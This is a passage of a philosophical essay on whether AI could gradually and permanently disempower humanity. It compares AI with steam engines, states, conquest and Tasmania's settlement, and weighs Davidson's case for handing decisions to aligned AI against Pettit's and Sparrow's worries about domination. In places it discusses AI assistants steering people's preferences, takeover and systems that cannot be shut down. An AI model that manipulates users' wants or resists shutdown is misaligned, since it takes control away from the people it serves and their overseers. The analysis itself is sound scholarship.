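Hayek's concession becomes important if AI lets somebody set other people's wants. No present system comes close to doing this for a whole population. The effects of persuasion are partial and usually fade, and they seem to come more from the information presented than from special knowledge of the listener.

AI can provide much better feedback than earlier advertisers had. A television advertiser saw only total sales some weeks later, and couldn't tailor the message to each viewer. An assistant that talks to someone every day can detect that an argument has failed and try another the same evening. Whoever sets the assistant's goals could, in principle, steer that person's wants instead of merely influencing them. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to gain unprecedented influence of this kind, possibly just as they stop depending on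 their citizens' taxes.

Hayek thought competition among producers and the example of other people protected consumers. Both protections could weaken even if AI became no more persuasive. If one company's assistant chooses a man's news, compares products for him and answers his questions, rival offers reach him only through that assistant. If he also spends his evenings with an AI companion, he has fewer friends whose tastes he might pick up.

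Suppose ten sources have equal influence on what a person wants, and nine of them are people. If the tenth is an AI assistant, it can move that person's preferences a tenth of the way towards any target. If it replaces six of the nine people, it can move those preferences seven tenths of the way without its messages becoming more persuasive. Real influences don't add up so neatly, but the example shows why experiments on single conversations could miss the main danger.

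Competition could also preserve some independence, because customers can change assistants and a company that pushed its users too obviously would lose some of them to rivals. But this protects people only if rival assistants push in different directions. If every company trains its assistant to win approval, the assistants may all reward the same easily satisfied wants, and switching would make little difference.

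The critic is right that human preferences were never independent of the economy and culture around them, but until now they have been largely independent of any one producer, which is enough for the inputs reply. AI could take this independence away. The critic's conclusion might then become true, but it would describe a loss rather than how things had always been.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture shapes what humans want, and this creates a problem for their warning. By their definition of alignment, a culture that led everyone to want whatever the machines produced would be perfectly aligned, because everyone's wants would be satisfied. They need to restrict the definition, perhaps to wants that people would still accept if they knew how they had acquired them.

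Colburn discusses a case, imagined by the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, that shows why even this may not be enough. A woman has been brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she disapproves of herself for not wanting to. If we ask which of these desires she accepts on reflection, she will choose obedience, because her upbringing also shaped how she reflects. Someone who had talked to the same assistant since childhood could be in a similar position. She might learn exactly how it had formed her tastes and approve of every step. To find out whether she would still approve after hearing the other side, she would have to talk it over with people the assistant had not taught.

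## Is the loss new? Comparison with engines, corporations and conquest

People lost influence to machines, institutions and conquerors long before AI, so a critic can accept that human inputs matter and still doubt that AI would cause a new kind of loss. We can test this doubt by asking, for some earlier losses, which of the four inputs people stopped supplying, which they kept supplying, and who gained.

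### Engines and the miners' strike

Steam engines mainly replaced muscle, though sometimes skill as well. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in the cotton trade in 1820 and fewer than 50,000 by 1850, because power looms had taken over their work. But a power loom couldn't mend a broken thread, repair itself or decide what cloth to make, so factories still needed people's labour and thought. They also needed workers willing to turn up and customers who wanted the cloth.

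Engines even gave some people new leverage. Britain's engines burned coal, and about a million miners dug it. When the miners went on strike in March 1912, Parliament passed a minimum-wage law for them within the month.

Kulveit and colleagues think AI differs from earlier machines in its breadth. Displaced workers used to move to tasks that machines couldn't do, but AI may be able to do those too. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also thinks AI's effects could be unlike those of earlier automation, because AI automates cognitive tasks, can spread across the world, has very general uses and matters to national security. He fears an extremely concentrated economy without democratic institutions, but he treats this as a tail risk and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

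A weaver's daughter could become a clerk because no engine could keep accounts. If AI can keep accounts, someone like her needs a third kind of work, most obviously a job that people want a person to do, such as a priest's. So the comparison with engines supports the claim that the loss is new only if AI can do nearly everything. If AI did three-quarters of all work and couldn't do the rest, the people who did the rest might be as powerful as the miners were.

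### States and companies as machines

Some writers think people gave up control to artificial systems centuries ago. David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, argues in *The Handover* (2023) that modern states and corporations are machines built out of human beings. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an "artificial man" and compared it to a watch. These machines outlive their members and do things no individual could, from ending epidemics to fighting world wars. Futurists call the moment when advanced AI transforms human life the "Singularity". Runciman calls the rise of states and corporations the First Singularity, so AI would bring the second.

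The statistician Cosma Shalizi had made a similar claim in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), which said that the Singularity was over by the end of 1918. He wrote that markets and bureaucracies treat even the people they are made of "like straw dogs", figures that people in ancient China made for a ceremony and then threw away. He and the political scientist Henry Farrell returned to the idea in *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), an article in The Economist. It takes up a popular joke that compares language models to shoggoths, the shapeless servants who rebel against their makers in a horror novel by H. P. Lovecraft. Farrell and Shalizi argue that markets and bureaucracies are much older monsters of the same kind.

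In *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of the essay, Farrell (2023) writes that villagers before the modern age knew the squire who demanded tribute from them, even if they hated him, but people now depend on systems too large for anyone to understand. A woman may lose her job because of a price change on another continent, or lose a benefit because an official form has no category for her, and have nobody to argue with.

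All three writers' accounts support the incoherence objection, because they describe long periods in which people did not control the systems they lived under. But they also help answer it. Farrell calls these systems "the condensate of collective human understanding". Runciman writes that states and corporations have not yet entirely escaped their human make-up, and adds that thinking machines may change this. A defender of the inputs reply can therefore agree that nobody controlled the market or the state, but point out that both still depended on people.

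### Can a replaceable part matter?

This answer is much weaker if the people in the machine added nothing of their own, and Runciman gives some reason to think they didn't. Hobbes wanted a state that fools could run as well as clever people could. Runciman also observes that people can serve as parts without having any say. He thinks employers treated the migrant workers who built Qatar's World Cup stadiums more like construction materials than like participants.

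But a part can be interchangeable and still be necessary. A watchmaker can swap any screw in a watch for another of the same size, but the watch will fall apart without any screws. A state that works equally well with any set of clerks still needs clerks who do as they are told. Hobbes's state therefore depends on their consent, though not on their intelligence. A single clerk has little influence because another can replace her, but clerks as a group keep their influence as long as only people can do the job.

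They may not use that influence. German railway officials timetabled the trains that carried Jews to the death camps, and charged the SS third-class fares, with half price for children. They supplied little besides labour and obedience. But in September 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, warned Danish politicians of a coming round-up, and more than 7,000 Jews escaped to Sweden.

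In a large organisation, even a small chance of refusal can be important. Suppose an order has to pass through 50 officials, each has a 2% chance of refusing or leaking it, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that somebody stops it is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If AI systems that always comply replace 40 of the officials, the chance falls to 18%, and if they replace all 50, it falls to zero. This assumes the officials decide independently. In practice they have similar training and fears, and they watch one another, so a whole office may comply, as the railway officials did.

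Governments seem to believe that human parts make a difference, since they will spend money to remove them. In the *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis after his book came out, Runciman compares nuclear deterrence to a game of chicken. A country can win by making sure that a robot presses the button, because a robot has no qualms. He says that China is investing massively in AI weapons to signal that it has fewer humans in the process than its rival. He also says that if AI weapons ever kill everyone, it will be because people lost control of their states and corporations, rather than of the weapons. This implies that people have had some control over both until now, which is less bleak than the idea that they handed it over long ago.

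In their later *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi describe in more detail what officials contribute. They still treat AI as another stage in a long industrial revolution, and argue that it cannot replace bureaucracy wholesale. When an official meets a case her instructions don't fit, she can use it to work out what the policy ought to mean. A statistical model is more likely to apply a category it has already learned, perhaps with great confidence, because its training rewards good average performance. Officials also have to choose between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. The Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency of the 1930s, had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. Leaders can't settle every such choice in advance, so people at all levels of an organisation make some of them.

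If this is right, AI will not replace officials as completely as the warning implies. But a government may dismiss them anyway, because software costs less or because its leaders overestimate what AI can do. Soon after the 2024 election, Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's programme of cuts to the American government, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that this didn't matter, since artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026. A government that dismisses officials for that reason loses their judgement, even if no machine can supply it.

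### Conquerors who needed workers and conquerors who didn't

Conquest usually moves influence from some people to others. Twenty years after the Norman Conquest of 1066, English landowners held only about a twentieth of the land in most of England. But the Normans still needed English peasants to plough it, and most people went on speaking English, which absorbed thousands of French words. In 1362 Parliament ordered lawyers to plead in English because so few people understood French. Slavery, as on the American cotton plantations, took away far more of people's influence, but enslaved people still did the work.

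In Tasmania, by contrast, the British settlers who began arriving in 1803 wanted the land but had little use for the people who lived there, since convicts from Britain could do the work. Within about thirty years, violence and disease had reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred, and the colonial government moved most of the survivors to a smaller island.

The conquest of Tasmania is closer than the steam engine to what David Duvenaud fears, because he expects the worst trouble when people occupy land that a machine economy could use. It is also a precedent for human redundancy, since those in power did not need a whole people under their control, and the result was catastrophic. That precedent makes the loss Duvenaud describes more credible, though less new.

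| Precedent | What people stopped supplying | Who gained influence | How far the losers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | Muscle and some craft skill | Factory owners, and later miners | Many of their children found other work |
| States and corporations | Very little, though rules limited their judgement | Officials, owners and voting majorities | Partly, through elections, courts and strikes |
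| The Norman Conquest | Very little | Norman lords | Largely, over several centuries |
| The settlement of Tasmania | Nearly everything | British settlers | Very little, with some land returned from 1995 |

In all four cases other people gained influence, and the losers sometimes won part of it back. *AI as Social Technology* gives an example of how hard this could be, even for people who could vote. Grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few crude grades, and the owners of grain elevators mixed good wheat with bad so they could sell all of it at the better grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the system was so technical. In 1871 Illinois finally put state officials in charge of inspection.

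### A data centre and a power station

Participants in a 2025 online discussion of how disempowerment could become permanent disagreed about whether it was new. One said that even if most of a country's citizens wanted a company to turn off a data centre, they couldn't reliably make it happen, and that a larger majority couldn't do it quickly. Companies already ignore laws, and a few people already hold much of the power. This participant thought critics could reasonably say that AI has had little to do with this.

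Another replied that this had stopped being true in the last couple of years, or earlier if we count other technologies that help turn money into influence, such as algorithmic trading and marketing. This participant leaned towards seeing disempowerment as the continuation of a trend, and said Duvenaud would instead stress that things change once people become redundant.

A third participant thought that a very large majority in the United States could get its way through Congress if it cared enough. If it failed, in this participant's view, that would be because power is unevenly spread among people, and humanity as a whole would not have lost power. The first participant replied that most people had still lost control.

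Majorities sometimes win this kind of fight. In a 1978 referendum, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected nuclear power, and a finished power station at Zwentendorf never started up. But Duvenaud told Wiblin that nobody ever held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. Austria could manage without one power station, whereas a government that feared a nuclear-armed rival would not have let voters decide. Whether citizens can close a data centre probably depends on whether their government sees it as more like the power station or the weapon. If ministers believe they are in a race, citizens may lose their say well before AI replaces them at work.

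That supports the view that disempowerment continues a trend, but a gradual trend can still end in a sudden change. On the five-member board described earlier, AI systems take one seat at a time but gain control all at once with the third. Citizens who can't close a data centre today can still strike, and their government still needs their taxes. The data-centre example is about how much influence they have now, while Duvenaud's point is about what stops them from losing the rest.

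Duvenaud's own account of history also makes the loss of political influence look less new. He calls liberal democracy an aberration and says that ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history. If so, they would be losing influence that they have had for two or three centuries at most. They would return to the position of medieval peasants, except that nobody would need their labour.

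### What would make the loss distinctive

Judging by these precedents, the loss would be new if people stopped supplying all four inputs at about the same time, this happened to everyone, no human gained the influence they lost, and they could not reverse the change. The warning supports some of these conditions much better than others.

It gives good reasons to expect several human inputs to be lost together. The same technology could do both the work and the thinking, and a ministry that replaces an official with AI also removes someone who could have refused an order. Preferences are the exception, because people with money could still influence what the economy produces unless AI agents ignored or shaped their wants.

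There is also a fair case that the loss would reach most people in most countries, since competition pushes firms and states everywhere to replace workers and soldiers. But competition is a much weaker reason to expect that the people who own or command the machines would lose their influence too.

The warning therefore has to assume that no human would benefit. Runciman asks whether states, corporations and AI systems could cooperate with one another and leave people out, which suggests how this might happen. A company that already pursues growth whatever its employees want might continue to do so with no employees. But somebody would still own its profits, and that person would benefit unless she could no longer spend the money or redirect the company. If a few families kept that power, nearly everyone else might lose at least as much as the English landowners did after 1066, but it would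 be a familiar kind of loss on a far larger scale.

The permanence of the loss is also mostly an assumption. Kulveit and colleagues warn of an "effectively irreversible" loss, and their argument from competition explains why no firm or country would give up AI alone, but it doesn't show that they could never agree to do so together. The post that started the discussion about data centres supposes that engineers know how to build AI systems that shut down when told to, though some systems in use may not be built that way. It then suggests reasons why people might still be unable to regain control: shutting the systems down might cut off things people need to live, the law might give AI systems a right to keep running, or governments might never coordinate well enough to act. Nobody has shown that any of these is likely.

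Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is that people are partly disempowered gradually, and then either fail to align an AI or face a much faster takeover. On this account, gradual replacement would weaken people, but the alignment failure or takeover would make their weakness permanent.

Still, recovery would be harder than after most earlier losses if people were no longer needed. After the Norman Conquest, English speakers waited almost three hundred years for Parliament to bring their language into the courts, even though their rulers depended on them for food throughout.

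## If machines gave people what they want, would anything be lost?

People would find it hard to win back lost influence if nobody needed them. But if machines served them well, they might not want it back, and one could argue that they would have lost nothing.

1. Human inputs matter only because they make outcomes answer to what people want.
2. Well-aligned AI could make outcomes answer to what people want at least as well, without human work or thought.
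3. So people need not lose anything of value when AI replaces those inputs.

The argument is awkward for a defender of the inputs reply, who has valued human inputs mostly for their results. She regretted the closing of the wheat market because farmers would no longer grow more wheat when people wanted more bread. If a machine grew more wheat whenever people wanted more bread, she would no longer have that complaint.

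### The case for handing over

Tom Davidson puts the case most clearly in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues wrongly assume that handing decisions to AI is bad. People are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, he says, and an aligned AI could be much better in all these ways. He compares leaving people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He expects people to end up doing almost none of the work or the deciding, and he welcomes this because he judges decisions by whether they are good for people or are what people would have wanted. He adds that handing over decisions could even increase people's effective control, just as a patient is more likely to get the result she wants by letting a surgeon operate than by operating on herself.

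Davidson's case depends on strong evidence that the AI is aligned. Without that evidence, he would want a human to ultimately own any company that AI systems ran.

Jan Kulveit asks whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, the people in office will simply approve whatever the systems decide. If the systems serve the president, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. That would help, though people would still have to find out whether their AI was really representing them. But the argument claims only that people *need* not lose anything, so one good arrangement would be enough to prove it.

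### Two islands

Imagine two islands, Alder and Birch, with 10,000 people each. Both have the same bread, houses, medicine and songs. On Alder, people bake the bread, set broken bones and argue in the council about where to build the harbour wall. On Birch, machines do all of this and never fail. If people on Birch start to prefer rye bread, the machines bake more rye, just as Alder's bakers would. If most of them want the wall somewhere else, the machines move it. Of the four human inputs, people on Birch have given up labour, thought and consent but kept their preferences, which gives them what Amartya Sen called indirect liberty. They also have 30 more free hours a week than people on Alder, who spend those hours at work.

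If human inputs matter only for their results, Birch is at least as good as Alder, and probably better because of the free time. Anyone who would still rather live on Alder must value something besides getting what she wants.

Such a preference might also come from a lingering doubt that the machines are reliable, so it helps to compare Birch with a better-known case. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. Chan notes in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* that many readers say they would not plug in, because they want to live their own lives and to be a certain kind of person. But people on Birch have real bread and real friends, whereas someone in Nozick's machine only seems to have them. Refusing to plug in is therefore weak evidence against Birch, unless people on Birch also let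 the machines run their lives.

### If the machines stopped serving

People on Alder can strike, and the history of states and their subjects suggests that being needed gives people some protection, though often not enough. People on Birch have nothing to withhold, so they depend entirely on the machines' reliability. Suppose there were a 1% chance each year that the machines would stop serving them, with no way back. The chance of this happening within 50 years would be

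1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk in any one year would have to be less than about one in 5,000. Alder's council could also turn against its people, but it would still need bakers and doctors, so the people would have some chance of putting things right.

A participant in the discussion of Davidson's post makes the same point about AI, arguing that even fairly serious misalignment might not end in catastrophe if people stayed economically indispensable. Being needed could therefore protect people if machines turned out to be less well aligned than they thought.

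Davidson answers that gradual disempowerment would give people time. They would understand the problem much better once it had begun, and they could use AI to help them respond. This is reasonable as long as they can still take back what they have handed over, but it is less reassuring about the last steps, after which they may be unable to. Another participant asks why political leaders so often listen to bad advisers today, if good advice is all they need.

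None of this makes Birch, as described, worse than Alder. But nobody choosing between the two could be sure that the machines were as reliable as described. That uncertainty is a good reason not to hand over anything irreversibly. Davidson could accept most of this argument, since he wants strong evidence first.

### A kind master

Philip Pettit's case of the servant with a kind master suggests that something could be wrong on Birch even if the machines never failed anyone. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that a person is dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, whether or not that agent ever does. Interference includes removing an option, penalising it, or deceiving the person about it. He gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes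 at election time, so that she speaks only with his permission. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traces the idea to ancient Rome, where being unfree meant having a master.

Pettit requires only enough protection for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Social pressure can sometimes provide this, as when a rich man leaves his neighbours alone because they would otherwise shun him. Shunning would presumably have less effect on a machine.

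*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's theory to superintelligent AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had said that if people were lucky, the computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow objects that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He considers the reply that a friendly AI would only carry out people's wishes. He answers that a government can do that without dominating its citizens only because they can check its power, ultimately by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so they would be free only if it was unable to act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a machine, and he adds that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake about what people's interests are.

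Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would show that we shouldn't want a perfectly good God to exist. He imagines people so corrupted by luxury that they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten them, and argues that an AI that could stop them would be better than one that could not. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some dominating power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy. Luck's examples support the view that domination can be worth accepting, but he agrees that people would still lose some freedom.

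A more serious difficulty is that Birch may not have a master. Pettit's definition requires an agent that knows it has the power to interfere, and he doesn't equate independence from another's will with complete self-sufficiency. A farmer depends on the rain, but the rain doesn't dominate her. If thousands of separate machines knead dough and mend roofs, and none can interfere in anyone's life at will, people on Birch depend on them much as the farmer depends on the rain. If one superintelligent system runs the whole island, Sparrow's argument applies. If a few families can reprogram the machines, those families are the masters.

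The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the more basic complaint is subordination, or ranking as somebody's inferior. Pettit reports him as holding that this can happen only between individual human beings. On that view, everyone on Birch could be subordinate to the families who controlled the machine, but not to the machine itself.

### Which kind of disempowerment?

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways in which people could be disempowered.

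- **Domination** is being under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach has power over her players but doesn't dominate them if they consent and she uses it for their benefit.
- **Incapacitation** is losing the capacity to build a good life, for example because people can no longer get food or form friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

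These can occur separately. In one of Bales's cases, people run a flourishing society on Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People are largely disenfranchised, although they still live well and govern themselves. Bales leaves open whether we should call this disempowerment.

He is writing about takeovers by AI systems, whereas Kulveit and colleagues warn of disempowerment without a takeover. Domination could still occur if people gave one system, or a few people, enough power to interfere with everyone else. But it doesn't follow merely from the spread of many separate machines.

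People can be incapacitated without a ruler. Bales mentions that many AI systems, each taking only a little, might together use up what people need, as locusts can strip a field. He sets this possibility aside because working out how so many systems would interact would take a separate paper. This outcome is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. It doesn't happen on Birch, because the machines provide for everyone.

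Disenfranchisement fits the warning best, since it requires only that people's influence disappears. Whether it has happened on Birch depends on which questions the machines let people decide. Bales allows that if people made a plan and AI systems carried it out after humanity had died out, humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation. So people who do no work can keep their influence if the machines follow their wishes on large questions as well as small ones. But if the machines take requests about bread and harbour walls while deciding what the island will be like in 300 years, people have lost their say over its future.

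Garfinkel's comparison of hunter-gatherers with the people in *The Matrix* helps show how much that would matter, because it separates influence on the long-run future from control over one's own life. A hunter-gatherer did not know that her descendants would farm, but she could help decide where to camp and whom to live with. People in the film's simulation only think they make such choices.

A woman on Birch could be in the hunter-gatherer's position. She might choose her home, her friends and how to spend her days, yet have no say in what the island becomes. On Alder, she was one of 10,000 people whose wishes affected the island's distant future, and even together they may not have affected it much, so she would lose very little influence by moving to Birch. Losing control of her own life would be far worse for her. A defender who regrets the loss of long-run influence is therefore speaking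 mostly for the islanders as a group, including those not yet born.

### From agents to recipients

The philosopher John Danaher fears that people would give up control of their own lives as well. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, he distinguishes moral agents, who take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, to whom others owe duties but who don't take charge of the moral side of their own lives. A baby is a patient and not yet an agent. Adults are both, to varying degrees, and illness can make someone more like a patient for a while. Danaher compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise. He argues that liberal societies are founded on respect for people's agency, and that AI threatens this foundation by leaving people little need or desire to exercise their agency.

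Losing one activity, such as driving, would not trouble him much, because people could use their agency elsewhere. He worries that AI will take over work, public decisions and private life together. Without work, people might live on a basic income, which he calls "agency-denying" because they would receive money instead of producing something to earn it. In government, an official might refuse someone's benefits because an algorithm flagged possible fraud. If she doesn't understand why the case was flagged and can't challenge the result, she is hardly exercising moral judgement. Private life would remain, but algorithms already match people with partners and devices already prompt them to exercise.

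Chan objects that Danaher hasn't shown that most people would let AI assistants run their private lives. People could exercise their agency by refusing, and some probably would, since many readers would not enter Nozick's experience machine. Chan admits that people who intend to resist may still give in. In rare cases, for instance, Claude users sent messages it had written for them and later regretted doing so.

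On Birch, a man can still keep a promise that requires a sacrifice, sit with a dying friend or own up to a lie. Davidson's argument doesn't require him to leave these things to a machine. Danaher's worry is therefore a strong objection to handing everything over to machines, but a much weaker one to letting them run the bakeries.

Public decisions are a harder case. On Alder, a woman who wants to move the harbour wall has to face the fisherman who would lose his mooring, and she may change her mind when she hears him. On Birch, the machines can weigh her wish against his without the two meeting. The machines may reach a fairer decision than the council would, but she and the fisherman no longer have to justify themselves to each other. Someone who values that practice has a reason to prefer Alder even if the wall ends up in the same place.

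### Work that nobody misses

Children and retired people can live very well without anyone needing their work, so a good life doesn't require being useful to the economy at every moment. They are weaker evidence about a society in which nobody is ever useful, because most children expect to work one day and most retired people already have. But some severely disabled people never do paid work, and it would be cruel as well as false to say that they can't live well.

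Much work is also dangerous, dirty or dull. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, report that in the United States, Black workers are 39% more likely than white workers to be injured at work, and Hispanic workers 27% more likely. Machines that took over mining, fishing and construction would spare people injuries and reduce this injustice. Danaher concedes that work can make people miserable, and that losing it could free them to use their agency in better ways if AI left them enough other things to do.

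Althorpe and Finneron-Burns examine five benefits that philosophers often find in work: income, excellence, community, meaning and contributing to society. They think people could get all but the last outside work. A state could pay everyone an income. A runner could still train to her limits even if robots provided all the sport people watched, and people could find friends and purpose in clubs, religion or politics.

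Contributing to society is different, because Althorpe and Finneron-Burns define work as activity that meets other people's needs. Someone on Birch could build houses as a hobby, but if a neighbour needed a roof, the machines would provide one. But Althorpe and Finneron-Burns doubt that losing the chance to contribute would be a reason to reject such a future. They think people value contributing because they depend on one another's work. If that dependence ended, contributing might no longer matter to anyone's self-respect.

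This is plausible where the need itself disappears. A doctor who has devoted her life to fighting a disease shouldn't regret its cure, even though it puts her out of work. But on Birch people still fall ill and need care as much as ever. Machines now treat them, so a nurse who wanted to look after them has lost the chance. If her grandchildren no longer share her wish, it may have become pointless, or they may have stopped wanting what they can't have.

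### What people can contribute

Other writers treat the chance to contribute as a matter of justice. In *Contributive justice and Meaningful Work*, Sayer (2009) criticises theories of economic justice for dealing almost entirely with what people get. He argues that what people do shapes who they become at least as much as what they get does, so justice should also cover what they are expected and able to contribute. Denise Celentano applies this idea to machines in *Labor automation for fair cooperation* (2023). Supporters of a basic income expect automation to benefit everyone's income, but Celentano argues that it should improve everyone's work too. A hospital that followed her advice might use machines for laundry and night-time paperwork so that nurses had more time with patients.

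Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, answers the objection that people who lose their work will find other, perhaps better, things to live for. He argues that people can't easily exchange one source of meaning for another, because their own histories have formed what matters to them. A woman who has baked for her village for 30 years may agree that painting is worthwhile and still find that it means little to her. Scripter is right that some such losses can't be made up. But he is writing about a transition in which some people have lost their work while others still have theirs. His argument shows that a baker would lose something by moving from Alder to Birch. It gives less reason to think that her granddaughter, who was born on Birch and never had a bakery, has lost anything.

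The granddaughter might still be needed in another way. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think that machines could change nappies and cook meals, but that they can't love a child or sympathise with a lonely old man. They also think the two kinds of care are hard to separate, because a father who changes a nappy is also talking to his baby. If so, even Birch would have some work that only people could do. People would need to share it fairly, since women have historically done most of it. It would also make people useful and perhaps give them a little leverage over one another, though not over the machines.

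Some people on Birch would also want their neighbours to rely on them to bake bread or set bones. This is a problem for the claim that machines could satisfy people's wants without human work, because a machine can give a woman a loaf but not the experience of feeding somebody who depends on her. A well-aligned machine might therefore leave some of the baking to her. Her neighbours would eat her bread, but they would need it only because the machine had held back, as a parent does when she lets a small child help with the washing-up.
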